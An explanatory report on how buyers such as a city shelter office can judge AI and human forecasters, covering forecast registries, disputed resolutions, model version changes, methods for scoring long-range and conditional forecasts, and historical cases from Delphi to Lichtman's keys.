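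Rhoades was also a co-author of the study that reported this. CSEP's scorers often have their own models in the tests, but the rules leave them very little discretion over the results. CSEP's money comes from US government agencies and a private foundation, according to SCEC's *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP)*, and not from fees that modelers pay for a score.

An AI vendor is unlikely to hand over its code, and often couldn't hand over the whole system because it relies on another company's model and live web searches. The closest substitute is for the registry to buy forecasts through an ordinary customer account without telling the vendor which one. The registry then tests what customers get, and the vendor can't give the registry's questions special treatment.

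### The registries that exist now

Metaculus is probably the most useful existing registry for a buyer. It dates forecasts, publishes track records and scores humans and bots on the same questions. Metaculus' *Question writing* allows only administrators to resolve a question, with no input from the person who wrote it. The site usually rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This keeps resolutions reliable but favors events with a clear public source, so a good Metaculus record is weaker evidence of skill on messier questions.

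Metaculus also has a small stake in the results. It sells tournaments, private versions of its site and the services of professional forecasters, and it runs the contests between those professionals and the bots. It headlined its spring 2026 results *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), although the gap wasn't statistically significant. But it kept essentially the same method for the first four contests, as *AI forecasting in 2026* notes, so it wasn't choosing a new method each time to suit the results.

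Long Bets, which the nonprofit Long Now Foundation has run since the early 2000s, is less useful for checking a track record. Two people bet money on opposite sides of a prediction at least two years ahead, and the winnings go to charity. They bet under their own names and can't quietly withdraw, but they choose their own subjects, and most make only one or two bets, far too few to judge a forecaster by.

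AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades "the loudest public predictions about AI" against archived sources. By early September it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted one as a hit. That 20% hit rate mostly reflects which predictions the site chose. For example, it added Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists in June 2026, long after the claim had failed. It also grades predictions as hits or misses without a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Two AI models check the verdicts. One is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company, and Musk is one of the forecasters the site grades. The site marked his prediction as a miss, but a registry should avoid that overlap. The site doesn't disclose its funding on its front page.

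Some forecasters grade themselves. The annual State of AI Report scored its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its success rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how one counts the partial hits. World Monitor, an AI forecasting service, publishes Brier and log scores for its own forecasts, but only for a rolling period, so old mistakes eventually drop out. It tells users not to rely on the scores while the record is under audit.

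Two newer projects are closer to what the shelter office needs, but neither has a track record yet. Forecast Registry proposes a credential based on hashes, outside timestamps and Brier scores, and aims to get insurance regulators to accept it. Calibration Ledger plans to open in the third quarter of 2027 if it meets conditions such as getting a signed letter of intent from an AI lab, a regulator or a university. A letter from a lab would make Calibration Ledger partly dependent on a company whose forecasts it might have to grade.

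### Disputed outcomes

Even a neutral scorer needs a clear question. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, the meanings of "regularly" and even "restaurant" were unclear, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

Disputes are worse when people have a lot of money at stake. Traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes how the contracts' outcome depended on whether official information or credible news reports should decide. A 90% forecast for Maduro would have a Brier score of 0.01 if he counted as the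 winner and 0.81 if he didn't. If five questions out of 200 were resolved against the forecaster like this, its average score would worsen by 0.02, as much as many of the leads that vendors claim.

Some blockchain markets settle disputes by a vote in which people with more of the market's tokens have more votes. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward and the others lose tokens, according to Chainlink's *Prediction Market Resolutions Explained*. This directly rewards guessing how other people will vote, though Chainlink, which supplies technology to such markets, argues that it gives voters a financial reason to be honest. A large token holder may also have bet on the outcome.

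On Manifold, a play-money market, the people who create questions normally resolve them too, and they may trade on them. If a creator gains a lot from an ambiguous resolution, moderators are supposed to give a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. ForecastBench takes questions and resolutions from Manifold, as Epoch AI notes, so a creator's self-serving decision could affect the scores of AI forecasters.

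Investors at a16z crypto suggest having an AI model settle difficult cases, with the model locked in before trading starts. The model would have no money on the result. But if it ran on the same general model as the forecaster, the two might misread a question in the same way, and the forecaster would get credit for its mistake. A simpler precaution is to rank the sources beforehand and use the highest-ranked one when they conflict. The registry should also mark every disputed question and publish the scores with and without those questions.

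### Is the tested forecaster the one on sale?

The name of an AI model often refers to whatever version its maker currently provides. When the maker updates the model, any forecasting system built on it may change too, even if the system's vendor hasn't changed its own program and doesn't know about the update. The track record the vendor advertises would then come from a different forecaster than the one it is selling.

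The system that earned a score can differ from the one people use, even when the vendor discloses the difference. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that xAI entered a preview of Grok 4.20 in ForecastBench and used the average of eight forecasts for each question. The company expected the full release to do even better. It may have been right, but someone who asks the released model once isn't using the system that earned the score. ForecastBench also waits 50 days after a system's first forecast before showing it on the leaderboard, so that enough questions can resolve. The wait is sensible, but the vendor may have replaced the system by the time its score appears.

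A contract can require the vendor to use fixed, dated versions of the models and to announce every change. The office can partly check compliance by asking the same 20 long-range questions every week. If the answers suddenly shift by ten percentage points without any relevant news, something in the system has probably changed. When the vendor announces a new version, the office can run both versions on the same open questions. If their forecasts never differ by more than one percentage point, the office knows before any of the questions resolve that the two versions' average Brier scores on them can't differ by more than 0.02. If the forecasts differ a lot, the new version needs its own track record.

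The shelter office can start without waiting for a perfect registry. It can write its own short-range questions, buy the forecasts through an ordinary account, and send each batch to the city clerk on the day it arrives. With a σ of 0.15, about 70 unrelated questions would usually be enough to detect a true lead of 0.05 over the office's spreadsheet, and they would cost $560 at $8 a forecast.

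## Questions that resolve too late or not at all

The shelter office can use seventy short-range questions to find out by spring whether the vendor's system beats a spreadsheet. If the city is also considering a permanent shelter, it will want forecasts that are harder to check. The city would have to wait 24 years to score a forecast of how many beds it will need in 2050. A flood will probably never destroy the building, so forecasts that put the risk at 1% and 0.1% will look equally good. And if the city builds the shelter, it will never learn how many people would have slept outside without it.

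A forecaster who underestimates the risk of a rare disaster can outscore a more accurate one for decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better score than one who correctly says 2%, and there is a 67% chance that it won't happen in the first 20 years. Betting play money against the forecaster is also a slow test. At the average rate of growth, a skeptic who bets on the correct 2% against a forecast of 0.5% takes about 230 years to turn $1 into $20.

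Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for the missing outcomes.

### Extrapolating from shorter horizons

The simplest substitute is the forecaster's record on questions that have already resolved. This helps only if short-range skill carries over to long-range questions, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and concluded that very little can be learned from them. Many were too vague. In one from 1964, "reliable" weather forecasts were predicted to be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Another, from 1967, put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources that could settle it disagreed substantially. Hardly any came with probabilities or a baseline, and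 as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved had gone back to check even the most prominent ones.

The best evidence came later, from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked a total of 47 specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. By 2022 all of these questions could be scored. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

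| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

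The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true frequency of changes, which nobody knew in 1997, but people still beat it at 10 and 25 years. Nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the 25-year events that happened, compared with 52% from non-experts, while spending roughly a minute on each country. On border questions, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew with the horizon 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear questions.

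Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which Tetlock had doubted in 2015. But only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers, so the experts' success rests on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, suggests that the good results may have come partly from easy questions and partly from unusually gifted forecasters.

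The same study shows how much a long-range record can depend on one event. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. There was no war, so the experts have the better average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out by 2007, their score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can rerun the period to find out whether the experts were right about the risk or everyone was lucky.

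The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, held partly to find out whose long-range views deserve trust, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about the next few years and about threats to humanity up to 2100. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Individual participants hadn't beaten two simple rules, "no change" and extending the current trend. They underestimated AI progress but overestimated green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was about 30 times too high. Because the errors ran in both directions, a user couldn't correct the forecasts by assuming that the world always changes faster, or always slower, than forecasters expect.

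Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions was almost unrelated to how large a risk people saw in the long run, so the record gave readers no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried participants. Short-range skill may still matter, because scores based on 38 questions are noisy and could hide a real connection.

### Early indicators

Another approach is to connect the distant question to nearer ones whose answers ought to change the forecast. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. A user could also ask how likely it is that a vaccine against most cold viruses will enter a large trial by the end of 2030, and what the chance of halving colds would be in each case. Suppose the system says 10% for the trial, 34% for halving colds if there is one, and 4% if there isn't. The numbers fit together:

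0.10 × 34% + 0.90 × 4% = 7%

In 2031 the system's forecast should be near 34% or near 4%, unless other news has moved it. If it is still 7% and the vendor can't point to such news, the user has evidence that the system's forecasts are inconsistent, nine years before the question resolves.

The indicator's value depends on how much its answer would reduce the uncertainty. If the system's numbers are right, learning the answer about the trial will lower the expected Brier score for the question about colds from 0.065 to 0.057, which is 12% of the way to a perfect 0.

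Real indicators can be much weaker. In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked which events would substantially change their minds. It turned their answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would move their forecast. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best indicator in the comparison was a large number of deaths caused by AI, followed by an ineffectual response. Those events would already be close to a disaster, yet the indicator provided only 6.3% of the information that a perfect one would.

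People can also disagree about whether an indicator means higher or lower risk. A reader of *Conditional Trees* was surprised that experts thought extinction more likely after a "warning shot", in which AI systems restrict many people's rights. The reader thought such an event might lower the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that in another of its studies, a group with similar views did expect lower risk after warning shots that killed many people.

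That dispute matters because outcomes test only part of the method. By 2031 everyone will know whether the vaccine trial happened, but the claim that a trial raises the chance to 34% will still be untested. Using several indicators makes the forecast less dependent on any one such estimate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions that show early which of several imagined scenarios is unfolding. Giving the questions in a cluster the same deadline also avoids the bias from early resolution.

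### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Engineers and policymakers sometimes need experts to estimate quantities that nobody will measure in time. Roger Cooke's *classical model* tests those experts on other quantities from the same field. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews how well it works.

1. An analyst writes "seed questions" from the field, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to the experts, or will be known soon.
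2. For every quantity, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
3. The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions fell, and calculates how likely a gap this large between the counts and those percentages would be if the expert's figures were well calibrated. This p-value is the expert's accuracy score.
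4. The analyst multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be accurate by giving enormous ranges.
5. Experts whose accuracy score is below a threshold get no weight. The others get weights in proportion to their combined scores.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions, and four of the true values are below the expert's low figure and four are above the high one. The ranges missed eight values, when they should have missed about two. The accuracy score is about 0.006, so this expert will probably have little or no influence on the result.

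The method can give most experts no weight, and the weights can change sharply when one question is removed. In one study with eight experts and 23 seed questions, one expert received 77% of the weight, another received 23%, and the other six received none. Leaving out a single seed question could move the leading expert's share to as low as 41% or as high as 100%. Bad experts can also score well on very short tests. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time still has a 24% chance of getting a better accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated colleague on five seed questions, and a 14% chance on ten.

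Cooke reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of 62 studies when analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. An earlier check by Clemen found that performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Clemen had removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others, which Cooke argues puts performance weights at a disadvantage.

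In Cooke's example, a coin lands heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads 80% and the other 20%, so they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight based on the remaining tosses. The combined forecast for the missing toss is then 68% heads, even though it landed tails. In the classical model too, removing a question tends to shift weight toward the experts who did badly on it.

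Cooke's objection is convincing, though he invented the model and the 45 wins were judged by his own scoring method. A bigger weakness is that nearly all of this evidence comes from other seed questions, because researchers have observed the quantities of real interest in only a few studies. An expert who knows this year's rents well may have no special knowledge about 2050.

The city could use seed questions to decide how much weight to give each AI forecaster. The answers would have to be unpublished, such as the city's own unreleased counts, because an AI model may have been trained on any published answer.

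### Scoring forecasters against each other

If nobody can observe the outcome, a tester can score forecasters on how well they predict one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) call this method *Reciprocal Scoring*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why it might produce honest forecasts. Several teams try to guess one another's answers without conferring. If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to guess.

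Karger and colleagues tested a method that scores forecasters against other forecasters instead of against outcomes. They used questions that did resolve, so they could check the result, and randomly assigned people to one kind of scoring or the other. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios and for judging which questions and explanations are useful.

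Scoring a forecaster by how closely it matches its peers fails when it has insight they lack. Suppose an AI forecaster correctly estimates that an event has a 40% chance and also correctly predicts that human experts will say 10%. If its penalty is the squared distance from their forecast, it is penalized 0.09 for reporting 40% and nothing for reporting 10%. The better it predicts the experts' forecasts, the more reliably it will report theirs instead of its own. Using other AI systems as the peers would help only if they had the same insight and didn't share the same mistakes.

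Economists have developed methods called *peer prediction*, which are meant to reward information instead of agreement. Suppose 30% of winters bring a bed shortage. An outreach worker has an 80% chance of finding the streets unusually busy early in such a winter, and a 30% chance early in any other winter. Two workers, Ann and Ben, visit different streets. If Ann reports busy streets, Bayes' rule gives a 57% chance that Ben found the same. If she reports quiet streets, the chance that Ben found busy ones is 35%. The tester treats that percentage as Ann's forecast of Ben's report and gives it a Brier score. As long as Ben is honest, Ann gets the best expected score by being honest too. The tester can score her as soon as both have reported, without waiting to see whether there is a shortage.

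But Ann and Ben can also score well without being honest. If both always report quiet streets without looking, each gets a Brier score of 0.126, compared with an average of 0.236 for two honest workers (lower is better). Ann also gets no credit for knowledge that doesn't help to predict Ben's report. Suppose the streets are quiet, but only Ann has heard that a landlord will evict 300 tenants in January. Reporting trouble would be right, but it would worsen Ann's expected score because Ben will probably report quiet streets. A superhuman forecaster would face this problem constantly, because it would know things that the forecaster it is scored against doesn't.

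### Checking that forecasts fit together

A *consistency check* tests whether a forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of logic, which requires neither outcomes nor peers. Fluri and colleagues proposed such checks in 2023 as a way for people to find mistakes in AI systems that outperform them.

Suppose the vendor's system gives a 40% chance that a flood will reach the shelter site by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance that one will by the end of 2035. Any flood by 2030 is also a flood by 2035, so the later date can't have the lower probability. If the vendor would bet at the system's odds, the city could sell it a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if there is a flood by 2030, buy one from it for 30 cents that pays $1 if there is a flood by 2035, and gain at least 10 cents whether or not a flood comes.

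| What happens | City pays out | City collects | Profit, with the 10 cents from the sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood by 2030 | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| First flood in 2031–2035 | $0 | $1 | $1.10 |
| No flood by 2035 | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The city makes money whether or not the river floods. It can also improve the forecasts without knowing anything about floods. If it replaces both numbers with 35%, the total Brier score for the two questions improves by 0.105 if the first flood comes between 2031 and 2035, and by 0.005 otherwise. So the city can prove that the system's answers are worse than another pair years before the questions resolve.

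*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses guaranteed profits like these to measure how serious an inconsistency is. It found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores. That makes the checks a useful early warning of poor accuracy, but the connection may not hold once vendors know that buyers use them. The paper also describes a program that adjusts a forecaster's answers to remove the inconsistencies, much as the city did with 35%. A vendor could use such a program to make a poor forecaster's answers consistent, but they might be barely more accurate.

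A forecaster with no knowledge can still pass many of the checks, because probabilities can be perfectly consistent without being based on any evidence. If it gives 50% to "the count will exceed 1,200" and 50% to "the count will not exceed 1,200", the two add up to 100%. Always answering 50% also passes the test with 2030 and 2035. Asking about three outcomes, of which exactly one must happen, would expose it, because 50% three times makes 150%. But the forecaster can then answer one third for each.

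Some consistency checks depend on an assumption as well as logic. A steady 1% risk each year gives a 63% chance over a century, and Tetlock and colleagues found that people usually raise their forecasts too little as the period gets longer. But a forecaster who says 1% for this year and 30% for the century may expect the danger to fade. The city should ask for the reason before counting the lower figure as an error.

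### Forecasts that begin with "if"

The city's question about what would happen if it built nothing is even harder to check. A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of one event if another happens, and nobody can score it if the condition isn't met. If each condition has a 5% chance, the city needs about 1,400 conditional forecasts to score about 70 of them. A forecaster can also attach bold claims to unlikely conditions with little risk to its record.

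Even perfect conditional forecasts can be bad advice. Suppose half of all winters are hard. The shelter office notices the signs, and leases a second building before 80% of hard winters but only 20% of mild ones. The lease halves the chance that the shelter will have to turn people away, from 60% to 30% in hard winters and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. The correct conditional forecasts are then

- with a lease: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
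- without a lease: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

A forecaster who gives these numbers is perfectly calibrated, so scoring will never reveal a problem. But anyone who read the numbers as advice would cancel the lease, even though turning people away is more common with a lease only because the office leases before hard winters.

The office needs a *causal forecast*, which says what would happen if it leased, or didn't, regardless of the signs. In this example, the causal forecast is 17.5% with a lease and 35% without. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate function when they control the condition. According to Alexander, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute think a causal forecast can be built from many conditional ones. In the shelter example, asking about hard and mild winters separately is enough. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce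 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast, though an AI system could do it at greater expense. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works, and leaving out one important factor could make the result wrong.

The researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected AI systems to gradually get better at conditional questions, but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters.

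The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilizations. A tester can load a saved game and play it forward hundreds of times, then change one decision and replay it hundreds more. The replays show what happens under each decision and let the tester estimate the true probability of an event, which is impossible with a real election or flood because it happens only once. If an event happens in 300 of 1,000 replays, its probability is about 30%, give or take a point or two, and the tester can compare a forecast with that figure instead of with a single yes-or-no outcome.

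Freeciv is much simpler than a city, but Alexander argues that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in both. This is plausible but untested. He gave no results in November 2026.

A user can sometimes create a fair test by choosing between actions at random. The office can't do that with a building, but it could toss a coin each night to choose which of two districts gets an extra outreach van. After a winter, it could compare results with and without the van and check whether the forecaster had predicted the difference. Randomizing also deals with the problem of forecasts that change behavior. If the system warns of a shortage and the city adds beds in response, the shortage may never come, and an ordinary score would penalize a useful warning.

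### What a user may infer

| Evidence | If the forecaster does well | If it does badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-range record | It is skilled on these subjects at this horizon, and on slow-moving subjects some of that may last | There is little reason to trust it at longer range |
| Early indicators | It can foresee the intermediate steps, though the last step is still untested | Its picture of how the future will unfold is probably wrong |
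| Seed questions | It deserves more weight than its rivals on similar quantities | It deserves less, if there were at least ten questions or so |
| Agreement with peers | It knows roughly what they know | Very little, if it may know more than they do |
| Consistency checks | It avoids some errors, but may know nothing | At least one of its forecasts is certainly wrong |
| Conditional record | It knows which events go together | It shouldn't guide decisions that depend on such questions |
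| Replayed games or coin tosses | It can tell causes from coincidences in that setting | It probably can't do so in harder settings |

For the permanent shelter, the city could ask the system today how many beds it will need in 2028, 2030, 2034 and 2050, and calculate the same numbers from a simple trend line. Four forecasts for one city are too few to judge by, so it should also get both sets of forecasts for several dozen other cities. If the system's accuracy advantage over the trend line shrinks from 2028 to 2030 and disappears by 2034, the city has no good reason to expect an advantage in 2050.

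## Forecasters who seemed reliable and were wrong

The city could run every available check on its AI forecaster and still regret relying on it. Kings, investors and newspaper readers have trusted forecasters with impressive records and suffered for it. For each of six well-known cases, this section describes the record people saw, how the forecaster failed, and whether any check would have revealed the problem beforehand.

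### Croesus and the oracle at Delphi

Croesus, who ruled Lydia in the sixth century BC, tested several oracles to learn which to trust before he went to war with Persia. According to Herodotus, in Godley's 1920 translation, he sent envoys to ask each oracle what he was doing on the hundredth day. After they had left, he thought of something that nobody could guess. When the day came, he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. The oracle at Delphi described the smell of tortoise and lamb, with bronze below and above.

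This was a good test in some ways. There were so many possible answers that a lucky guess was very unlikely, and the envoys couldn't leak a secret they didn't know.

Croesus then asked the oracle at Delphi about attacking Persia, and it told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and lost his own empire. The prophecy would have counted as right whichever empire fell, which Croesus could have discovered beforehand by asking which one the oracle meant. His earlier test had also measured the wrong skill, because knowing what is in a distant pot today is different from predicting who will win a war next year.

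The record is also doubtful. Herodotus wrote roughly a century later, and a commentary from VIVA Pressbooks notes that only Delphi's reply was recorded. People had much less reason to repeat stories about oracles that answered wrongly.

### The *Literary Digest* poll

The American magazine *Literary Digest* picked the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. *Epic Fail! The Literary Digest's Poll of the 1936 Election* credits the magazine for calling the close 1916 race, but notes that the other four elections were landslides.

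In 1936 the *Literary Digest* mailed ballots to 10 million people and got 2.4 million back, according to Kenyon Bulletin's *Great (and disastrous) moments in polling*. Of those who chose one of the two main candidates, 57% wanted Alf Landon and 43% Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote and 523 of the 531 electoral votes, as LibreTexts' *The Presidential Election of 1936* reports, and the magazine soon went bankrupt.

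The Literary Digest's 1936 presidential election poll received 2.4 million ballots but was off by 19 percentage points. In a random sample of that size, chance would typically have shifted the result by about 0.03 points. The usual explanation is that the poll missed poorer voters because its addresses came from sources such as telephone directories and car registrations. But a 1937 Gallup poll found that people with telephones and cars had also favored Roosevelt. The larger problem was probably that Roosevelt's supporters were less likely to return their ballots.

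George Gallup, who was just starting out and used a different method, did give a warning. According to course notes from DePaul University, he called the election for Roosevelt after surveying 50,000 people, and predicted the *Digest*'s wrong result by surveying only 3,000. The magazine might also have been able to correct its own poll. In *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, Chance, Kerr and Palmer suggest that students try adjusting the results for bias with information collected at the time.

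### Top grades for mortgages

Credit rating agencies grade debts by how likely borrowers are to repay them. Companies with the top grade, AAA, had very rarely defaulted within a few years, so investors treated AAA debt as nearly risk-free. Before 2008 the agencies gave the same grade to thousands of securities that paid investors from home loan payments. One agency, Moody's, rated $4.7 trillion of these securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reports that Moody's gave 9,029 mortgage securities its top grade in 2006 alone.

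A US Senate subcommittee found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that Moody's and Standard & Poor's, starting in July 2007, cut the vast majority of their AAA mortgage ratings to junk. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 bundles of such securities.

In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (Weill, 2010), a Moody's executive said the company believed in early 2007 that the securities had enough protection against losses. Some employees at the agencies were less confident. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes an internal email from before the downgrades that compares watching the housing market to watching a hurricane move up from Florida.

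Investors could have asked for the rating agencies' record on mortgage securities during a fall in house prices. The agencies had little data from such a period, and little on the newer, riskier mortgages. They had a real track record in rating company debt, but that was a different field. The large number of ratings wasn't reassuring either, because thousands of them depended on the same house prices.

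The companies selling the securities also paid for the ratings. The Senate panel suggested that regulators rank the rating agencies by accuracy. A grade like AAA isn't a probability, so someone would first have to say what default rate each grade stands for before the agencies could be ranked properly.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used web searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out about two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and at first matched them closely.

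Google Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, according to BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google's engineers had searched a huge number of search terms for those that best matched a small amount of flu data. Some terms about high school basketball matched well because both seasons are in winter. The engineers removed those terms by hand, but the system still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. Google also kept changing its search engine, which probably changed what people searched for.

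A comparison with a simple baseline would have revealed the problem. Lazer and Kennedy (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did. Anyone with a spreadsheet could have checked this as the errors accumulated. The search data was still useful, since combining it with the old CDC figures worked better than using either alone.

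### A 90% record that outsiders couldn't inspect

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, forecasts political decisions with a computer model based on game theory. The model's inputs are experts' judgments of what each player wants, how much influence each has and how much each cares. His reputation rests largely on a reported accuracy of 90%. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, says in a Hoover Institution article that the agency arrived at this figure by testing the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known.

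Nobody has shown that Bueno de Mesquita is a bad forecaster, but outsiders couldn't check the 90% accuracy figure. He made most of his forecasts privately for companies and governments. The CIA has released some of the questions from its test but not their dates. One question was "What will Japan's foreign trade policy look like?", and it is hard to say what would count as a wrong answer.

The figure also lacked a baseline. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) says Feder found that the experts who supplied the model's data also pointed in the right direction 90% of the time. The model's advantage was precision. It was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts, and Feder reported that it was right whenever it disagreed with them.

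Bueno de Mesquita's defense is that he and others have published hundreds of forecasts from his models in peer-reviewed journals and books, generally before the outcomes were known, and that some of these competed directly with other models. He also tested a newer model against simple rules. Using only data from 1980, it predicted how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. These were its average errors on a 100-point scale:

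| Years | New model | "No change since 1980" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

The model's forecast looks good after 1990, but it was a backtest. Although the data stopped in 1980, the man who designed the model knew that the Cold War had ended.

In a test on European Union decisions, the new model's average error was 8.9 points on the nine issues with complete data, compared with 11.8 for a weighted average of the countries' starting positions. On all 162 issues, the errors were nearly the same, at 22.8 for the model and 22.5 for the weighted average, although the model was missing one of its inputs on most of them.

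The forecasts published in advance are much better evidence than either backtest or the famous 90% figure, so a buyer should score all of those forecasts and ignore the 90%.

### Allan Lichtman's keys

The historian Allan Lichtman predicts presidential elections with 13 true-or-false statements about matters such as the economy and scandals. If six or more are false, he predicts that the party in the White House will lose. A week before the 2024 election, Marino (2024) wrote in *Five reasons why Allan Lichtman ’67 is predicting a Harris victory* that Lichtman had called elections correctly since 1984. Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but Donald Trump won both the popular vote and the Electoral College.

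"I admit that I was wrong," Lichtman wrote the next day (The Washington Times, 2024). He later said that the keys depend on a "rational, pragmatic electorate", and that disinformation, some of it spread by Elon Musk, meant this condition no longer held (FOX 5 NY's *Predictor Allan Lichtman was wrong about Trump’s win*). Disinformation may well have mattered, but he could excuse any miss this way unless he can tell before an election whether voters will be rational enough.

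Lichtman's critics also dispute his earlier record. In 2000 he predicted that Al Gore would win. Gore won the popular vote but not the presidency, and Lichtman counts this as a success in his book because the keys predict the popular vote, according to iMediaEthics' *Did Professor Allan Lichtman Correctly Predict the Winner*. In 2016 he predicted Trump, who won the presidency but not the popular vote, and he counted that as a success too. Under either rule alone, he was right in nine of the ten elections up to 2020, and he was right in all ten only if the rule changed between 2000 and 2016.

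Lichtman says he changed what the Keys predict in time for 2016. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* (2024) disputes this, quoting him writing in 2016 that "the Keys predict the popular vote". In an earlier reply to the magazine, *Allan Lichtman's Response*, he argued that his predictions had been difficult to make. For example, he had predicted Ronald Reagan's reelection in April 1982, when only 43% of Americans approved of Reagan. The editors answered that he hadn't addressed their main point about 2016.

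Choosing the rule beforehand would have settled this argument, but it wouldn't have warned anyone that the 2024 forecast would be wrong. Nine out of ten is still a good record. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 1% of the time, though several of those elections were easy to call. One miss in ten is also what we should expect from a forecaster who is right 90% of the time.

### Four kinds of failure

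Bueno de Mesquita's claimed 90% accuracy was unverified. The prophecy to Croesus was ambiguous, and so was Lichtman's 2016 forecast, at least as he later counted it. Google Flu Trends failed because the timing of flu and what people searched for changed. Changed conditions probably also explain the *Digest*'s failure, since the same kind of poll had worked in earlier elections. The rating agencies relied on a record from another field, as Croesus did when he trusted the oracle about a war because it had correctly said what he was cooking. Lichtman's 2024 miss may need no special explanation.

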